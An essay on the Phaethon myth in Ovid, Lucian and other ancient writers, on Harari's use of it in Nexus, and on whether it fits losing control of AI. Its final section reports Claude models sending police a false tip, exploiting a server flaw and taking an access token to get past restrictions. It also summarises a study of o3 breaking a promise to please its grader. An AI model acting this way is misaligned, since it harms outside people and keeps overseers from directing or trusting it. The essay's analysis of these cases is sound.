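# Phaethon and the sun chariot in Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus

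## The myth of Phaethon in Ovid and other ancient sources

In Greek myth, Phaethon, the Sun's son, drives his father's chariot for a day, loses control of the horses and sets the earth on fire. The historian Yuval Noah Harari retold the story in the prologue to *Nexus* (2024), a book on information networks from the Stone Age to artificial intelligence. The story is part of his warning about powers that people cannot control.

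The fullest surviving version is in the *Metamorphoses*, a long Latin poem about transformations that the Roman poet Ovid wrote around AD 8. The Phaethon story takes up more than 400 lines and is the longest single episode in the poem, as the Latinist Philip Hardie points out in *Riding with Phaethon*. Ovid uses the Roman names for the gods, so Zeus, their king, is called Jupiter.

### Ovid's version

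In A. S. Kline's translation, reprinted in Baylor University's *Phaethon in Ovid*, Phaethon boasts that his father is the Sun, and his friend Epaphus, a son of Jupiter, tells him he is mad to believe everything his mother says. Phaethon is too ashamed to answer. He asks his mother, Clymene, for proof. She has a mortal husband, Merops, but she swears by the sun overhead that the Sun is Phaethon's father and tells him to go and ask the god himself.

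At the palace in the east, the Sun immediately acknowledges Phaethon as his son. To remove any doubt, he promises Phaethon any favour he likes before hearing the request, and swears to it by the Styx, the underworld river by which gods take their oaths. Phaethon asks to drive the chariot for a day.

The Sun regrets the oath but cannot take it back, so he tries to dissuade Phaethon. He warns that no other god can drive this team, not even Jupiter. The road is so steep at dawn that fresh horses can hardly climb it, and so high at noon that the Sun himself is often afraid to look down. At the end it plunges towards the sea. The sky turns the other way, so the driver has to hold his course against it. The constellations along the route are live beasts, and the horses breathe fire and barely let even the Sun control them. The Sun also argues that if Phaethon wants proof of who his father is, his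 father's fear for him is proof enough. He offers Phaethon anything else in earth, sea or sky, but Phaethon still wants the chariot.

So the Sun rubs Phaethon's face with an ointment against the flames and gives him instructions. Phaethon should spare the whip and pull on the reins, because the horses run fast enough on their own. He should follow the old wheel marks, which curve across the sky. If he goes too high he will burn heaven, and if he goes too low he will burn the earth: "The middle way is safest." Even then, the Sun asks him one last time to take the advice and leave the horses.

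Phaethon loses control of the chariot before he can follow or disobey his father's instructions. The horses are used to carrying a god, and they bolt when they feel how light he is. Ovid compares the chariot to a ship without ballast. Phaethon does not know where the track is, and could not steer the team back to it if he did. He looks down, his knees shake, and he wishes he were Merops's son after all. For a while he can neither manage the reins nor let them go. Then he sees the Scorpion spread across the sky, wet with venom, and drops the reins.

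With nobody driving, the horses run up among the stars and then down close to the ground. The high places catch fire first. Fields, forests, cities and whole peoples burn, and Ovid lists at length the mountains and rivers affected. The Nile hides its head in terror, a joke about the river's source, which no Roman had found. The sea shrinks, dead seals float on their backs, and the ground cracks so deeply that daylight reaches the underworld.

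Phaethon can no longer stop the chariot, so the goddess Earth lifts her scorched face and complains to Jupiter. She appeals first to justice and finally to his self-interest. If she deserves to die by fire, she says, it should at least be his fire. But she has spent every year under the plough, supplying grazing for the herds, crops for people and incense for the gods. If Jupiter does not care about her, he might care about his brother Neptune, whose sea is drying up. If neither moves him, he should look at the sky, because both poles are steaming and his own palace will fall if they melt.

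Jupiter has no clouds or rain left to put out the flames. He calls on the gods, and the Sun in particular, to witness that the world will perish unless he acts, then kills Phaethon with a thunderbolt. The chariot breaks into pieces and the body falls like a shooting star into the Eridanus, the river that Romans identified with the Po. Phaethon's sisters weep over his grave until they turn into poplars, and their tears harden into amber.

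The Sun then refuses to go back to work, and for a day the only light comes from the fires. He tells the other gods that someone else should drive, preferably Jupiter, who would find out how strong the horses are and learn that a boy who failed to manage them did not deserve to die. The gods plead with him, and Jupiter excuses his use of the thunderbolt and adds threats. In the end the Sun rounds up the horses and whips them, blaming them for his son's death. In Kline's *Metamorphoses Book II*, Jupiter then checks the walls of heaven for damage, finds them sound, and starts restoring the streams, grass and forests of Arcadia, the region of Greece he cares for most.

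### Whose fault it was

Ovid leaves the blame unsettled. The Sun calls his own promise rash before the ride, but afterward he accuses Jupiter and the horses. Lucian, a Greek satirist of the second century AD, turned the argument over blame into a short comic scene in his *Dialogues of the Gods* (*Dialogi deorum*), which H. W. and F. G. Fowler translated in 1905. Zeus scolds the Sun for trusting the chariot to "a silly boy" and sarcastically supposes that he had no idea how delicate the work was. The Sun admits that he knew, but says that he held out for a long time and gave way only when the boy cried and Clymene joined in.

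In this version the Sun has sworn no oath, so he could have refused Phaethon and lacks the one good excuse he has in Ovid. He first taught the boy how to stand, how to hold the reins, how far to climb and where to start descending, but the training made no difference because the horses soon noticed that the Sun wasn't driving. Zeus lets the Sun off this time but threatens to strike him with the thunderbolt if he ever sends such a substitute again. He tells him to mend the broken pole and wheel and drive the chariot himself.

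The Athenian playwright Euripides told the story much earlier, in a tragedy of about 420 BC of which some 325 lines or parts of lines survive. In his version, Phaethon has grown up believing that Merops is his father, and the favour he claims is one that the Sun promised Clymene when they were lovers. The biggest difference from Ovid is that the Sun accompanies Phaethon on the ride. A messenger reports that the Sun mounted another horse and rode behind the chariot, shouting to his son where to turn, but Phaethon still dies. The play was one of Ovid's main sources, according to Hardie, but Ovid dropped the escort, so his Phaethon drives alone.

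Plato's *Timaeus*, a dialogue of about 360 BC, gives the myth a natural explanation. An Egyptian priest tells the Athenian lawgiver Solon that the story really refers to a shift in the bodies that move around the earth, and to great fires that recur at long intervals. In this account nobody is to blame for the fire, and keeping Phaethon out of the chariot would not have prevented it. The Roman poet Lucretius, who wanted to explain nature without the gods, told the story with some relish in the first century BC and then rejected it. He wrote that fire sometimes prevails when enough of its matter gathers in one place.

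Other writers used Phaethon to explain features of the world. The historian Diodorus Siculus, quoted in translation on the mythology website Theoi, wrote that the runaway horses burned the Milky Way into the sky and then scorched the land. The oddest version, in an essay on astrology attributed to Lucian and available through the Perseus digital library, makes Phaethon a student of the heavens who worked out the sun's course but died before finishing his theory. People who did not know this came to believe the story of the chariot.

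### Moderation, bad heirs and great daring

Writers who kept the boy and the chariot did not agree on the lesson either. The most obvious lesson, moderation, does not explain the accident very well, because the Sun's advice to keep to the middle way is only useful if the horses obey the driver. Hardie connects that advice with the "golden mean" of Ovid's older contemporary Horace, who told a friend to sail neither too far out to sea nor too close to the rocks. Horace was closer to the plot in another ode, where he used Phaethon as a warning against aiming above one's station. Ovid later made a similar point from exile, listing Phaethon among people who would have done better to live out of sight.

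In Rome the story also had an uncomfortable political side. Augustus, the first emperor, had to find a successor, and Hardie reads the episode partly as a story about succession. The Sun's palace recalls the temple of Apollo next to Augustus's house. A statue of the Sun's four-horse chariot stood above the temple's pediment. A generation later, the comparison became explicit. The biographer Suetonius reports that the emperor Tiberius used to say that in bringing up young Gaius, better known as Caligula, he was raising a snake to bite Rome and "a Phaethon for the world." The remark puts Tiberius in the place of the father who hands over the reins. Alison Sharrock sets the passage at the head of her study, *Ovid's Phaethon* (2025).

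Rulers and their enemies went on using the image. The poet Lucan told Nero that the earth would have nothing to fear if he took over the Sun's chariot after his death, though some readers have suspected that he meant the opposite. A 1689 medal for the coronation of William and Mary in Britain showed Jupiter striking Phaethon down, with a Latin motto about saving the whole from being consumed. Phaethon presumably stood for James II, whom they had replaced. Christopher Marlowe's conqueror Tamburlaine, by contrast, compares himself to Phaethon as a boast.

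Marlowe had some basis for that in Ovid. The nymphs who bury Phaethon carve an epitaph on his tomb that does not reproach him for the burnt cities. In Hardie's translation, it says that he could not control the chariot but that "at least it was in a great endeavour that he fell." Kline's rhyming version, in which he dares everything and is betrayed by weakness, is a little less generous. Hardie thinks Ovid felt some kinship with the boy, since as a poet he was also attempting something enormous and might fail. Hardie compares the epitaph with a maxim in *On the Sublime*, an ancient treatise on grand writing attributed to Longinus: "to miss a high aim is to fail without shame." The parallel is close, but in that passage, which the Attalus website gives in English, Longinus is describing bad writers, who rely on this maxim and end up pompous.

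### The burning earth

These readings all concern the driver or his father, but Sharrock studies the damage to the world. Comparing Ovid with the other surviving versions, Sharrock finds that Ovid is almost alone in caring what the fire does to the earth. Plato's priest covers it in half a sentence. In what survives of Euripides' version, it is Phaethon's corpse that smoulders. Apollonius, in his third-century BC epic about the Argonauts, mentions only the foul smoke still rising where the body fell and the birds that drop out of the air above it. Manilius, an astronomical poet writing within a few years of Ovid, gives the earth two lines and asks why anyone complains about it, which Sharrock suspects is a dig at the *Metamorphoses*.

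Ovid spends some eighty lines on burning nature and about two on cities and their peoples. Sharrock also notes that forest fires were familiar in epic poetry, but almost always as similes. The *Iliad* has five, each describing a warrior, his armour or an army, whereas Ovid describes an actual forest on fire. Earth's speech is rarer still, and Sharrock finds no good evidence of a comparable scene in any earlier telling.

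There are two reasons for caution. Much ancient poetry is lost, including a play by Aeschylus about Phaethon's sisters, so Ovid may have had a model that no longer survives. And not everyone finds the passage sad. In 1975 the classicist Karl Galinsky called the disaster a heatwave and thought the tone comic. He quoted the seventeenth-century poet John Dryden, who complained that Ovid tickles his readers when he ought to move them to pity. Sharrock allows that there may be dark humour in the scene, but replies that forest fires were much less frightening to both critics than they are to people today. The comparison with the surviving texts holds whether or not the passage is comic.

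Sharrock then reads the episode in the light of global heating, calling it a "reverse premonition", visible only with hindsight. Snow disappears from mountains that had always kept it, and the cold does not save Scythia, in the far north. Earth warns Jupiter that his own comfortable house will burn with the rest. Hardie makes the same connection more briefly and adds that Vulcan, the god of technology, made the chariot.

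Sharrock rejects as simplistic the idea that Ovid "got there first" on climate change. In Ovid, the earth heats up because the sun comes closer, not because greenhouse gases trap more of its heat, and the sea shrinks instead of rising. Global heating also comes from an enormous number of ordinary acts, so removing one person can't stop it, as it does when Jupiter strikes down Phaethon. The difference Sharrock calls fundamental is that Ovid's Jupiter restores the rivers and forests at the end and carries on as before.

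## What Harari takes from the two fables and what he rejects

According to Penguin Random House's page for *Nexus*, Harari was born in Israel in 1976 and lectures in history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He is best known for *Sapiens*, a popular history of humankind.

Harari begins the prologue to *Nexus* by asking why humans are so self-destructive if they are so wise. He tells the story of Phaethon in nine sentences as one old answer, then follows it with a second fable.

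### Goethe's apprentice

The second fable is "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (*Der Zauberlehrling*), a ballad that the German poet Johann Wolfgang von Goethe wrote in 1797. The apprentice speaks nearly all of it. His master has gone out, and the boy, who has been watching what the old man says and does, wants to "work wonders too". He orders an old broom to stand on two legs, gives it a head and sends it to the river to fetch water for a bath.

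The broom works very fast. When the tub and all the basins are full, the boy tells it to stop and realises that he has forgotten the word that turns it back into a broom. He shouts at it, threatens to catch it, and finally splits it with a hatchet. He briefly thinks he is safe, but both halves stand up and go on fetching water. With the hall and the steps flooding, he calls for his master and admits that he can't get rid of the spirits he summoned. The poem ends with the sorcerer sending the brooms back to their corner and telling them that only the old master can call them up as spirits.

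Harari's version of the sorcerer's apprentice story differs a little from Goethe's poem. In Harari's version, the sorcerer leaves the boy some chores, including fetching water, and the boy enchants the broom to save himself the work. Goethe's apprentice has no chores and wants to try out the magic. He also once knew how to stop the broom, or thought he did, whereas Harari's apprentice doesn't know how. Later in the prologue, Harari has the apprentice steal a secret spell book, which isn't in the poem either.

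These changes are small, but Harari also adds his own maxim, "never summon powers you cannot control." Goethe's sorcerer doesn't lecture the boy. He tells the brooms that summoning is the master's job, and the master evidently uses the same spirits without flooding the house. The maxim is compatible with that, since the master has the control the boy lacks. But Goethe's ending is about who is qualified to use the magic, and the maxim leaves open whether anybody is.

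### The argument of the prologue

Many people know the maxim as Harari's message about AI. In the prologue it comes early in a longer argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Many traditions have held that a fatal flaw in human nature tempts people to pursue powers they don't know how to handle.
2. The stories of Phaethon and the apprentice are warnings of this kind, and their lesson is the maxim.
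3. Humanity has ignored the warnings. It has upset the climate and created algorithms that may escape its control.
4. The fables don't help with what to do next. They offer only the hope that a god or a sorcerer will come to the rescue, which is dangerous because it encourages people to give up responsibility.
5. The fables fail because they misunderstand where power comes from. In each of them one person gains enormous power and misuses it out of hubris and greed. In reality, power always comes from cooperation between large numbers of people.
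6. People therefore misuse power because of the way they build large networks of cooperation, and not because of individual psychology. This is what Harari calls a network problem.
7. More exactly, it is an information problem. Information holds networks together, and large networks have kept order by spreading fictions. People who get bad information will probably make bad decisions, however wise and kind they are.

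Harari accepts the fables' warning that people have a "tendency to summon powers we cannot control", and he repeats those words when he introduces the network problem. He rejects the fables' explanation for this tendency and the remedy that goes with it.

In August 2026 Harari told *The Economist* that on current trends AI would quite probably take control within ten years, but that this was not inevitable. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026), he added that claims of inevitability often come from the heads of AI companies and relieve them of responsibility. He objects to fatalism, as he still does to the fables' faith in a rescuer, because it gives people an excuse to do nothing.

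The step from individual psychology to networks needs the most support, and the prologue supports it mainly with a question about Germany. Harari grants that greedy and cruel people abuse power, but he asks why a society would hand power to its worst members. Most Germans in 1933 were not psychopaths, so why did they vote for Hitler? He answers that Nazism, like Stalinism, was a very powerful network held together by deluded ideas. He doesn't think such networks are bound to collapse because of their lies. The Axis powers came close to winning the Second World War, and he thinks Stalin and his heirs had a reasonable chance of winning the Cold War.

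The example does show the part voters play, which the fables leave out. But it doesn't remove psychology from the explanation, because the fictions would not hold anyone together if individuals weren't ready to believe flattering or frightening stories. Harari's "always" is also stronger than the rest of his argument needs. If most power depends on cooperation, most misuse of power will involve the way people cooperate.

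One sentence in the prologue may use Phaethon to stand for climate change and the sorcerer's apprentice to stand for AI. Harari writes that humans have "driven the earth's climate out of balance" and have "summoned billions of enchanted brooms", among them drones and chatbots, which may unleash a flood of consequences. "Driven" suggests the chariot, and "summoned" and "flood" clearly come from Goethe. The pairing is an inference, as Harari doesn't spell it out and "driven out of balance" is an ordinary phrase. But it fits the heat in Phaethon's story and the obedient brooms in the apprentice's. Later in the prologue, Harari asks whether people can trust algorithms to make wise decisions, and compares the gamble to trusting an enchanted broom.

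### Hubris, greed and good advice

Harari's reading of the Phaethon myth as a story of hubris has decent support in Ovid. In Brookes More's 1922 translation of the *Metamorphoses*, Phaethon is "glad to boast", and his friend Epaphus calls him "puffed up". The narrator calls him audacious when he arrives at the palace, and the Sun tells him that he is mortal and has "aspired to things immortal". But even in that speech, the Sun blames the boy's ignorance and youth more than his pride.

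Greed is much harder to find in the two fables. Phaethon turns down the Sun's offer of anything else in the world because he wants to show people whose son he is, a motive Harari mentions in his retelling. Goethe's apprentice isn't greedy either. He is vain about his magic, but he only wants water for a bath, and he begs the broom to stop as soon as the basins are full.

Harari also gets the order of events wrong for both boys when he says that a person acquires power and "is then corrupted". Phaethon is proudest before the horses move, and once they bolt he is terrified. He never controls the chariot, so he doesn't abuse its power. Both boys are incompetent, and both know it well before anyone comes to help.

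The biggest omission in Harari's retelling is the oath. In his version Phaethon insists "until the sun god relents", which makes the Sun sound like a father who gives in to nagging. Lucian's Sun does give in like that, but Ovid's has no choice once he has sworn. A more careful promise would have prevented the fire even if Phaethon had been just as proud.

Harari has Helios warn that no human can control the horses, so the danger lies in humans overreaching. In Ovid, the Sun also warns that even Jupiter couldn't drive them. Phaethon also has help getting the chariot running. In the translation that Baylor University reprints, Vulcan has built the chariot, the Hours harness the horses on the Sun's orders, and the sea goddess Tethys opens the gate without knowing what is about to happen to her grandson.

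The Sun gives Phaethon a good deal of advice, first against going and then about how to drive. Finally, he suggests that Phaethon stay on the ground and watch him light the world. That is sensible advice for anyone about to take on a power they can't handle, and it is fairly close to the maxim.

Harari's complaint is narrower than it first sounds, however, because he says that people have already summoned the brooms and asks what they should do next. The Sun's advice is for someone who hasn't left yet, or whose horses still obey. Ovid suggests nothing Phaethon can do once he has dropped the reins. Earth argues her case to Jupiter before he acts, but the remedy is still a thunderbolt from a god. The apprentice likewise fails to save himself. He tries force, which doubles the number of brooms, and then shouts for his master. Harari is right about how the stories end, though he overstates his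 case if he means that they contain no useful advice at all.

A defender of Harari could accept all these corrections and keep his main point. In both plots, one person's error causes the disaster, and neither contains an institution that could prevent the error. The Hours harness the horses because the Sun tells them to. Nobody at the palace has the job of checking who is driving, or the authority to refuse him. The gods gather only after Phaethon is dead, to beg the Sun to go back to work. The sorcerer goes out without making sure that someone in the house remembers the word. A reader will learn from these stories to be humbler or to watch sons and apprentices more closely, but not how to organise a palace or a workshop so that one mistake doesn't cause a fire or a flood.

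Harari leaves out the oath, although it helps his case and makes Ovid's story fit the network problem better than his summary does. An oath that no god can take back is a rule for living together, and here it forces a loving and well-informed father to do something he knows will end in disaster. This is close to Harari's claim that wise and kind people can make terrible decisions because of how a network works, although the Sun's problem is a bad rule, not bad information.

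### The naive view of information

Harari also rejects the idea that more and better information would fix the trouble caused by bad information, which he calls the naive view of information. He writes that the fables are too pessimistic about individuals, while the naive view is too optimistic about large networks.

On the naive view, enough information leads to truth, and truth leads to both power and wisdom. Harari's main example is medicine. One doctor with one patient may not find the cause of an epidemic, but thousands of doctors with data on millions of patients probably will. People who hold this view accept that information can be wrong or that someone may be lying, but they think the solution is more information, such as giving journalists access to medical records when doctors hide the truth.

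People who hold the naive view of information extend the same reasoning to values, where it is much less plausible. Scientists who discover a new pathogen can use the knowledge to make a vaccine, but if they or their rulers hold a racist ideology, they might make a weapon. On the naive view, racists are misinformed and will eventually change their minds if they learn enough biology and history. Harari admits that the real view is more nuanced than his sketch, but he finds versions of it over a long period. An 1858 editorial on the telegraph declared it impossible for "old prejudices and hostilities" to survive such an invention. In 1989 Ronald Reagan predicted that the microchip would bring down totalitarian control, and Mark Zuckerberg later said that Facebook would help people understand each other.

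Harari thinks Google's mission statement, to organise the world's information and make it accessible to everyone, sums up the view best. He imagines Google replying to Goethe that one apprentice with a stolen spell book will probably cause a disaster, but that many apprentices with free access to all the world's information will make useful brooms and also learn to handle them wisely.

In a section called "Google versus Goethe", Harari first argues Google's side, using Goethe's own family as evidence. Goethe was the eldest of seven children, and only he and his sister Cornelia lived to age seven. Four of his own five children died within two weeks of birth, probably from rhesus disease, in which the mother's immune system attacks the blood of the fetus. According to Harari, the disease killed about half of affected babies in the 1790s and now kills fewer than 2 percent. Three of the twelve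 children in the two generations reached adulthood.

The wider figures that Harari gives show how much has changed:

| Children who reached the age of fifteen | Share |
|---|---|
| Germany, around 1797 (estimate) | about 50% |
| Germany, 2020 | 99.5% |
| World, 2020 | 95.6% |

Harari says that the Goethes' child losses were "not exceptional", but by his own numbers they lost children at well above the German rate, probably because of rhesus disease. This doesn't affect his argument, which rests on the rise in child survival from about half to nearly all. He says this would have been impossible without collecting and sharing huge amounts of medical data, so in this case the naive view was right.

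This is a large concession, because the same kind of big network that supposedly predisposes people to use power unwisely has saved an enormous number of children. Harari's claim about networks therefore has to be about a tendency that some networks overcome, and the interesting question is how they do it.

Harari counters that the extra information hasn't stopped people from heating the climate or building more powerful weapons. He says political leaders already know about these dangers but are still moving closer to a global war. This is good evidence against the view that information is enough for wisdom, but it doesn't show that information makes things worse, which he suggests only with a "perhaps". He thinks AI, the most powerful information technology so far, will soon test the question, and he considers it a new kind of case because it can make decisions itself.

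Harari also does not recommend distrusting all information. He criticises what he calls the populist view, in which information is just a weapon for gaining power. Some populists tell their followers to trust no institution and do their own research. Harari replies that one person cannot collect climate data from the whole world, let alone obtain reliable records from past centuries. He makes the same objection to the fables, in which one person acts alone, because power, like knowledge, comes from large numbers of people working together.

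### How the maxim travelled

The maxim has spread more widely than the argument around it. When *The Guardian* published an extract from the book in August 2024, the headline began with "Never summon a power you can't control", followed by Harari's name. A reader who saw only the headline would take the maxim as his own advice about AI and would not know that he goes on to criticise the stories behind it.

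Reviewers have done something similar with Goethe's poem. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* calls it a "guiding metaphor" of the book and quotes the maxim as Harari's lesson. David Meyer's 2025 review in getAbstract Journal, *Uncontrollable Power*, also presents the maxim as Harari's lesson from the story and applies it to religion and AI. Both reviews mention the chore of fetching water, but Meyer's has hundreds of brooms, which is closer to the Disney cartoon than to Goethe's poem, where there are two.

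Meyer's review leaves out Phaethon but includes most of Harari's objection to the fables. Meyer explains that power comes from social cooperation and that no sorcerer is waiting to save the world.

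## How far the myth fits the loss of control over AI

People who control a system can set its direction, correct it when it goes wrong and stop it. They can lose one of these abilities and keep the others, so "losing control" covers several different accidents, and the two fables describe only some of them.

### Three ways to lose control

Phaethon is too weak to control the chariot, which the Sun drove safely the day before. Nothing is wrong with the horses or the chariot, so a better driver would have prevented the fire. The equivalent in AI would be an untrained operator taking over a system that its engineers run safely.

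The apprentice can direct the broom, which fetches water as he told it to, but he can't give the command that stops it. A computer program can fail in the same way if it keeps following an instruction to the letter long after the person who wrote it would have wanted it to stop. A working stop command solves this problem completely.

Neither fable has a servant that chooses its own means or ends. If the broom could choose its means, it might find the path to the river blocked and break into a neighbour's cellar for water. It would still be filling the apprentice's bath, but in a way he never chose. If the broom wanted the house flooded, it would have a reason to keep the apprentice from saying the word that stops it, so knowing the word might not save him. Ovid's horses come a little closer because they bolt without any order, but they have no plan.

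### Tool or agent

Harari is mostly worried about a servant that can make decisions and act on them. In *Nexus* he writes that AI "isn't a tool – it's an agent", whereas a person decides what to do with a tool. He warns that AI could sharpen existing human conflicts or come to rule all humans. The first could happen even if AI had no ends of its own, since people could use it against their rivals. The second is much further from the fables of Phaethon and the sorcerer's apprentice. Harari thinks algorithms are a much bigger gamble than the apprentice's enchanted broom, which seems right if AI is an agent, because the apprentice at least knew what the broom would do next.

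Some critics reply that Harari confuses the tool with its users. Dialektika's *The Philosophical Misdiagnosis of AI by Yuval Noah Harari*, a response to an article he wrote for *The Economist*, argues this about ChatGPT. It describes the chatbot as a mirror of human language that produces nothing until somebody types a prompt. In one example, "The sky is" gets the reply "blue", and a fuller instruction gets a fuller sentence. The essay denies that ChatGPT is autonomous, but adds the qualification "At least not now".

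Goethe's broom also needed a prompt, but once the apprentice had given the order, he had no say in what it did. Control depends on how much a system decides between the instruction and the result. A chatbot that finishes a sentence decides very little, and a person reads the answer before anything else happens. The AI agents of 2026 can take a single instruction and then visit websites, run code and fill in forms, often with nobody watching each step.

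### Claude on real websites

In October, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published some evidence about such agents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The cases it covers mostly came from a review of Anthropic's own test records. According to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026), the review began in July with cybersecurity tests, in which Claude attacks a practice system and should have no internet access. Anthropic then added tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. It looked for incidents as serious as some it had already disclosed, found none, and went on to look for milder ones.

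In the oddest case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's job was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". In July it landed on a page about the murder and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page gave no description. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms.

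The objection that models only answer prompts is literally true here, since somebody at Anthropic wrote one, but no person chose the website, the task or the wording of the tip. The objection is stronger as a point about responsibility, because people decided to send a model to random live websites with an incomplete list of prohibitions, and calling Claude an agent doesn't excuse them.

In other cases Claude got past obstacles. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool it needed on a university's server for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a software flaw to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5, while working on a researcher's statistics project, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping."

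This resembles the broom in the neighbour's cellar, because people had set the goals and Claude chose the means. The police tip is closer to Goethe's original broom, since Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone for a purpose. Even in the more serious incidents it had disclosed earlier, Anthropic found that the models took harmful actions but kept to the exercises they had been given.

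So Anthropic directed Claude imperfectly, because its instructions and restrictions did not convey everything the company wanted. It was also slow to correct Claude. It found the police tip on September 28, more than two months after Claude sent it, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". Stopping Claude was easier. The apprentice could not stop his broom, but Anthropic was able to switch off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It did this long after Claude had sent the tip.

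It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. Anthropic was investigating its own product, and Rijo points out that it did not say how many incidents there were or how many records it had reviewed. The company also says that its new monitoring tools blocked every case it described, which is encouraging, but it already knew about those cases.

### Working for the grader

Claude's workarounds served goals that people had set. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies something closer to a model's own goals, namely whether it does what its developers want or what it thinks will earn a high score.

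The question comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that aims for a high score behaves the same as one that follows their intentions. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research distinguished between the two by changing what the model believed about its grader.

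Researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other these preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to get the job done. The researchers ran this test on an earlier and a later snapshot of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

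| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later snapshot was far more sensitive to what the grader supposedly rewarded. It already broke the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before the researchers trained it on any documents, so the documents about finishing the task did not make it dishonest. But it broke the promise only 9 percent of the time after training on documents that said the grader would reward honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task.

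The researchers also tested trivial preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though more strongly in some tests than others. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

These findings bear on directing and correcting AI, but the experiment did not test stopping it. Developers direct a model partly through its grader, so it can learn the wrong thing from a flawed grader. Similarly, if developers correct a bad habit by penalising it, the model may learn only that graders mark it down in that setting, and may behave differently where there seems to be no grader or a careless one.

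The snapshots were not the version of o3 that the public used, and the promise test is a single artificial situation. Højmark and colleagues also don't try to distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal. Harari's scenario of AI ruling over humans depends a good deal on that difference, because a model with a hidden goal would have a reason to resist people who tried to change or stop it.

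### Where the myth fits

The myth fits AI best in showing how people ignore warnings. The Sun knows the horses better than anyone and predicts disaster, but still hands over the reins. Some of the people who warn about AI also build it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists losing control of AI among the risks of the technology that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, builds, which puts him in the position of both the Sun and Phaethon. His reason for continuing is that authoritarian powers may build AI if careful companies don't. Unlike the Sun, who is bound by his oath, Amodei can revise this judgement, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

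The myth fits the rivalry between AI companies less closely. Phaethon wants to answer a friend's taunt. AI companies compete for customers and investors, and Amodei says that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" that makes the risks worse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees, but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning that race. But Phaethon's friend doesn't want the chariot for himself, so Phaethon could give it up and lose only some pride. A company that stopped developing AI would leave the work to its competitors. Harari's idea of a network problem describes this pressure to continue better than the myth does.

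In both cases, harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. In Ovid, Phaethon's ride burns cities whose people had no say in who drove the chariot. Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip during a test they had not asked to take part in. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police as saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". The damage was small because the tip was flagged as spam and nobody investigated it.

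### Where it breaks down

In the myth, the Sun drives the chariot every day, so he warns Phaethon from experience, and order returns when he takes the reins again. Nobody has yet controlled an AI system stronger than today's, so if one runs out of control, there will be no expert to take over. Warnings about such systems extrapolate from weaker ones, which makes them less certain than the Sun's, but the same lack of experience makes confident reassurance equally hard to justify.

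The horses also stay the same, while AI improves. Companies increasingly use AI to design better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. According to Noahpinion, whether to curb this process is the biggest question in the debate about slowing down AI. Someone who has learned to manage one model may not be able to manage the next. On the other hand, Phaethon can't use one horse to restrain another, whereas Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

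The best reason to think the myth too gloomy is that AI developers release one model after another and can fix faults in between, as Anthropic is trying to do after its review. Phaethon gets only one ride, and his first mistake kills him. Fixing faults between releases works only if the faults are visible and early accidents are small enough to recover from. The o3 experiment is a reason to doubt that faults will be visible, since a model that optimizes for the grader's reward looks well behaved as long as the grader rewards the right things.

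The myth also differs from AI in having only one chariot, which Jupiter can stop with a single thunderbolt. Many organisations build AI, so more developers and outside researchers have a chance to notice a problem, and one company can learn from another's mistakes. But one company's decision to stop doesn't stop the rest.

### Who could stop it

In the myth, Jupiter stops Phaethon, but there is no such god to stop AI. Harari says that gods and sorcerers are human inventions, like chariots and algorithms. If he is right, people will have to create any power that could halt AI. In 2026 some of the people building AI began to ask for such a power.

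In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for less than a stop. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety and compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine unless someone can turn it off, and not disabling the brakes. On that reading, the signatories mainly want to keep the ability to stop. Their request that the tools be developed suggests that governments don't yet have them.

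Amodei went further in November and outlined legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give evaluators working inside them the kind of access employees have. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and let the government block risky training. One limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Amodei still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, but wants developers to "slow down enough" to steer safely.

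Most of these measures would help people to direct and correct AI. Evaluators inside a company could spot a problem early, but without legal authority they would be like the Sun in Euripides' play, shouting directions from behind. Only the power to block training would stop anything, and it would be used earlier than Jupiter's thunderbolt, which he throws when much of the earth has already burned. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily, but in November the legislation was only an outline.

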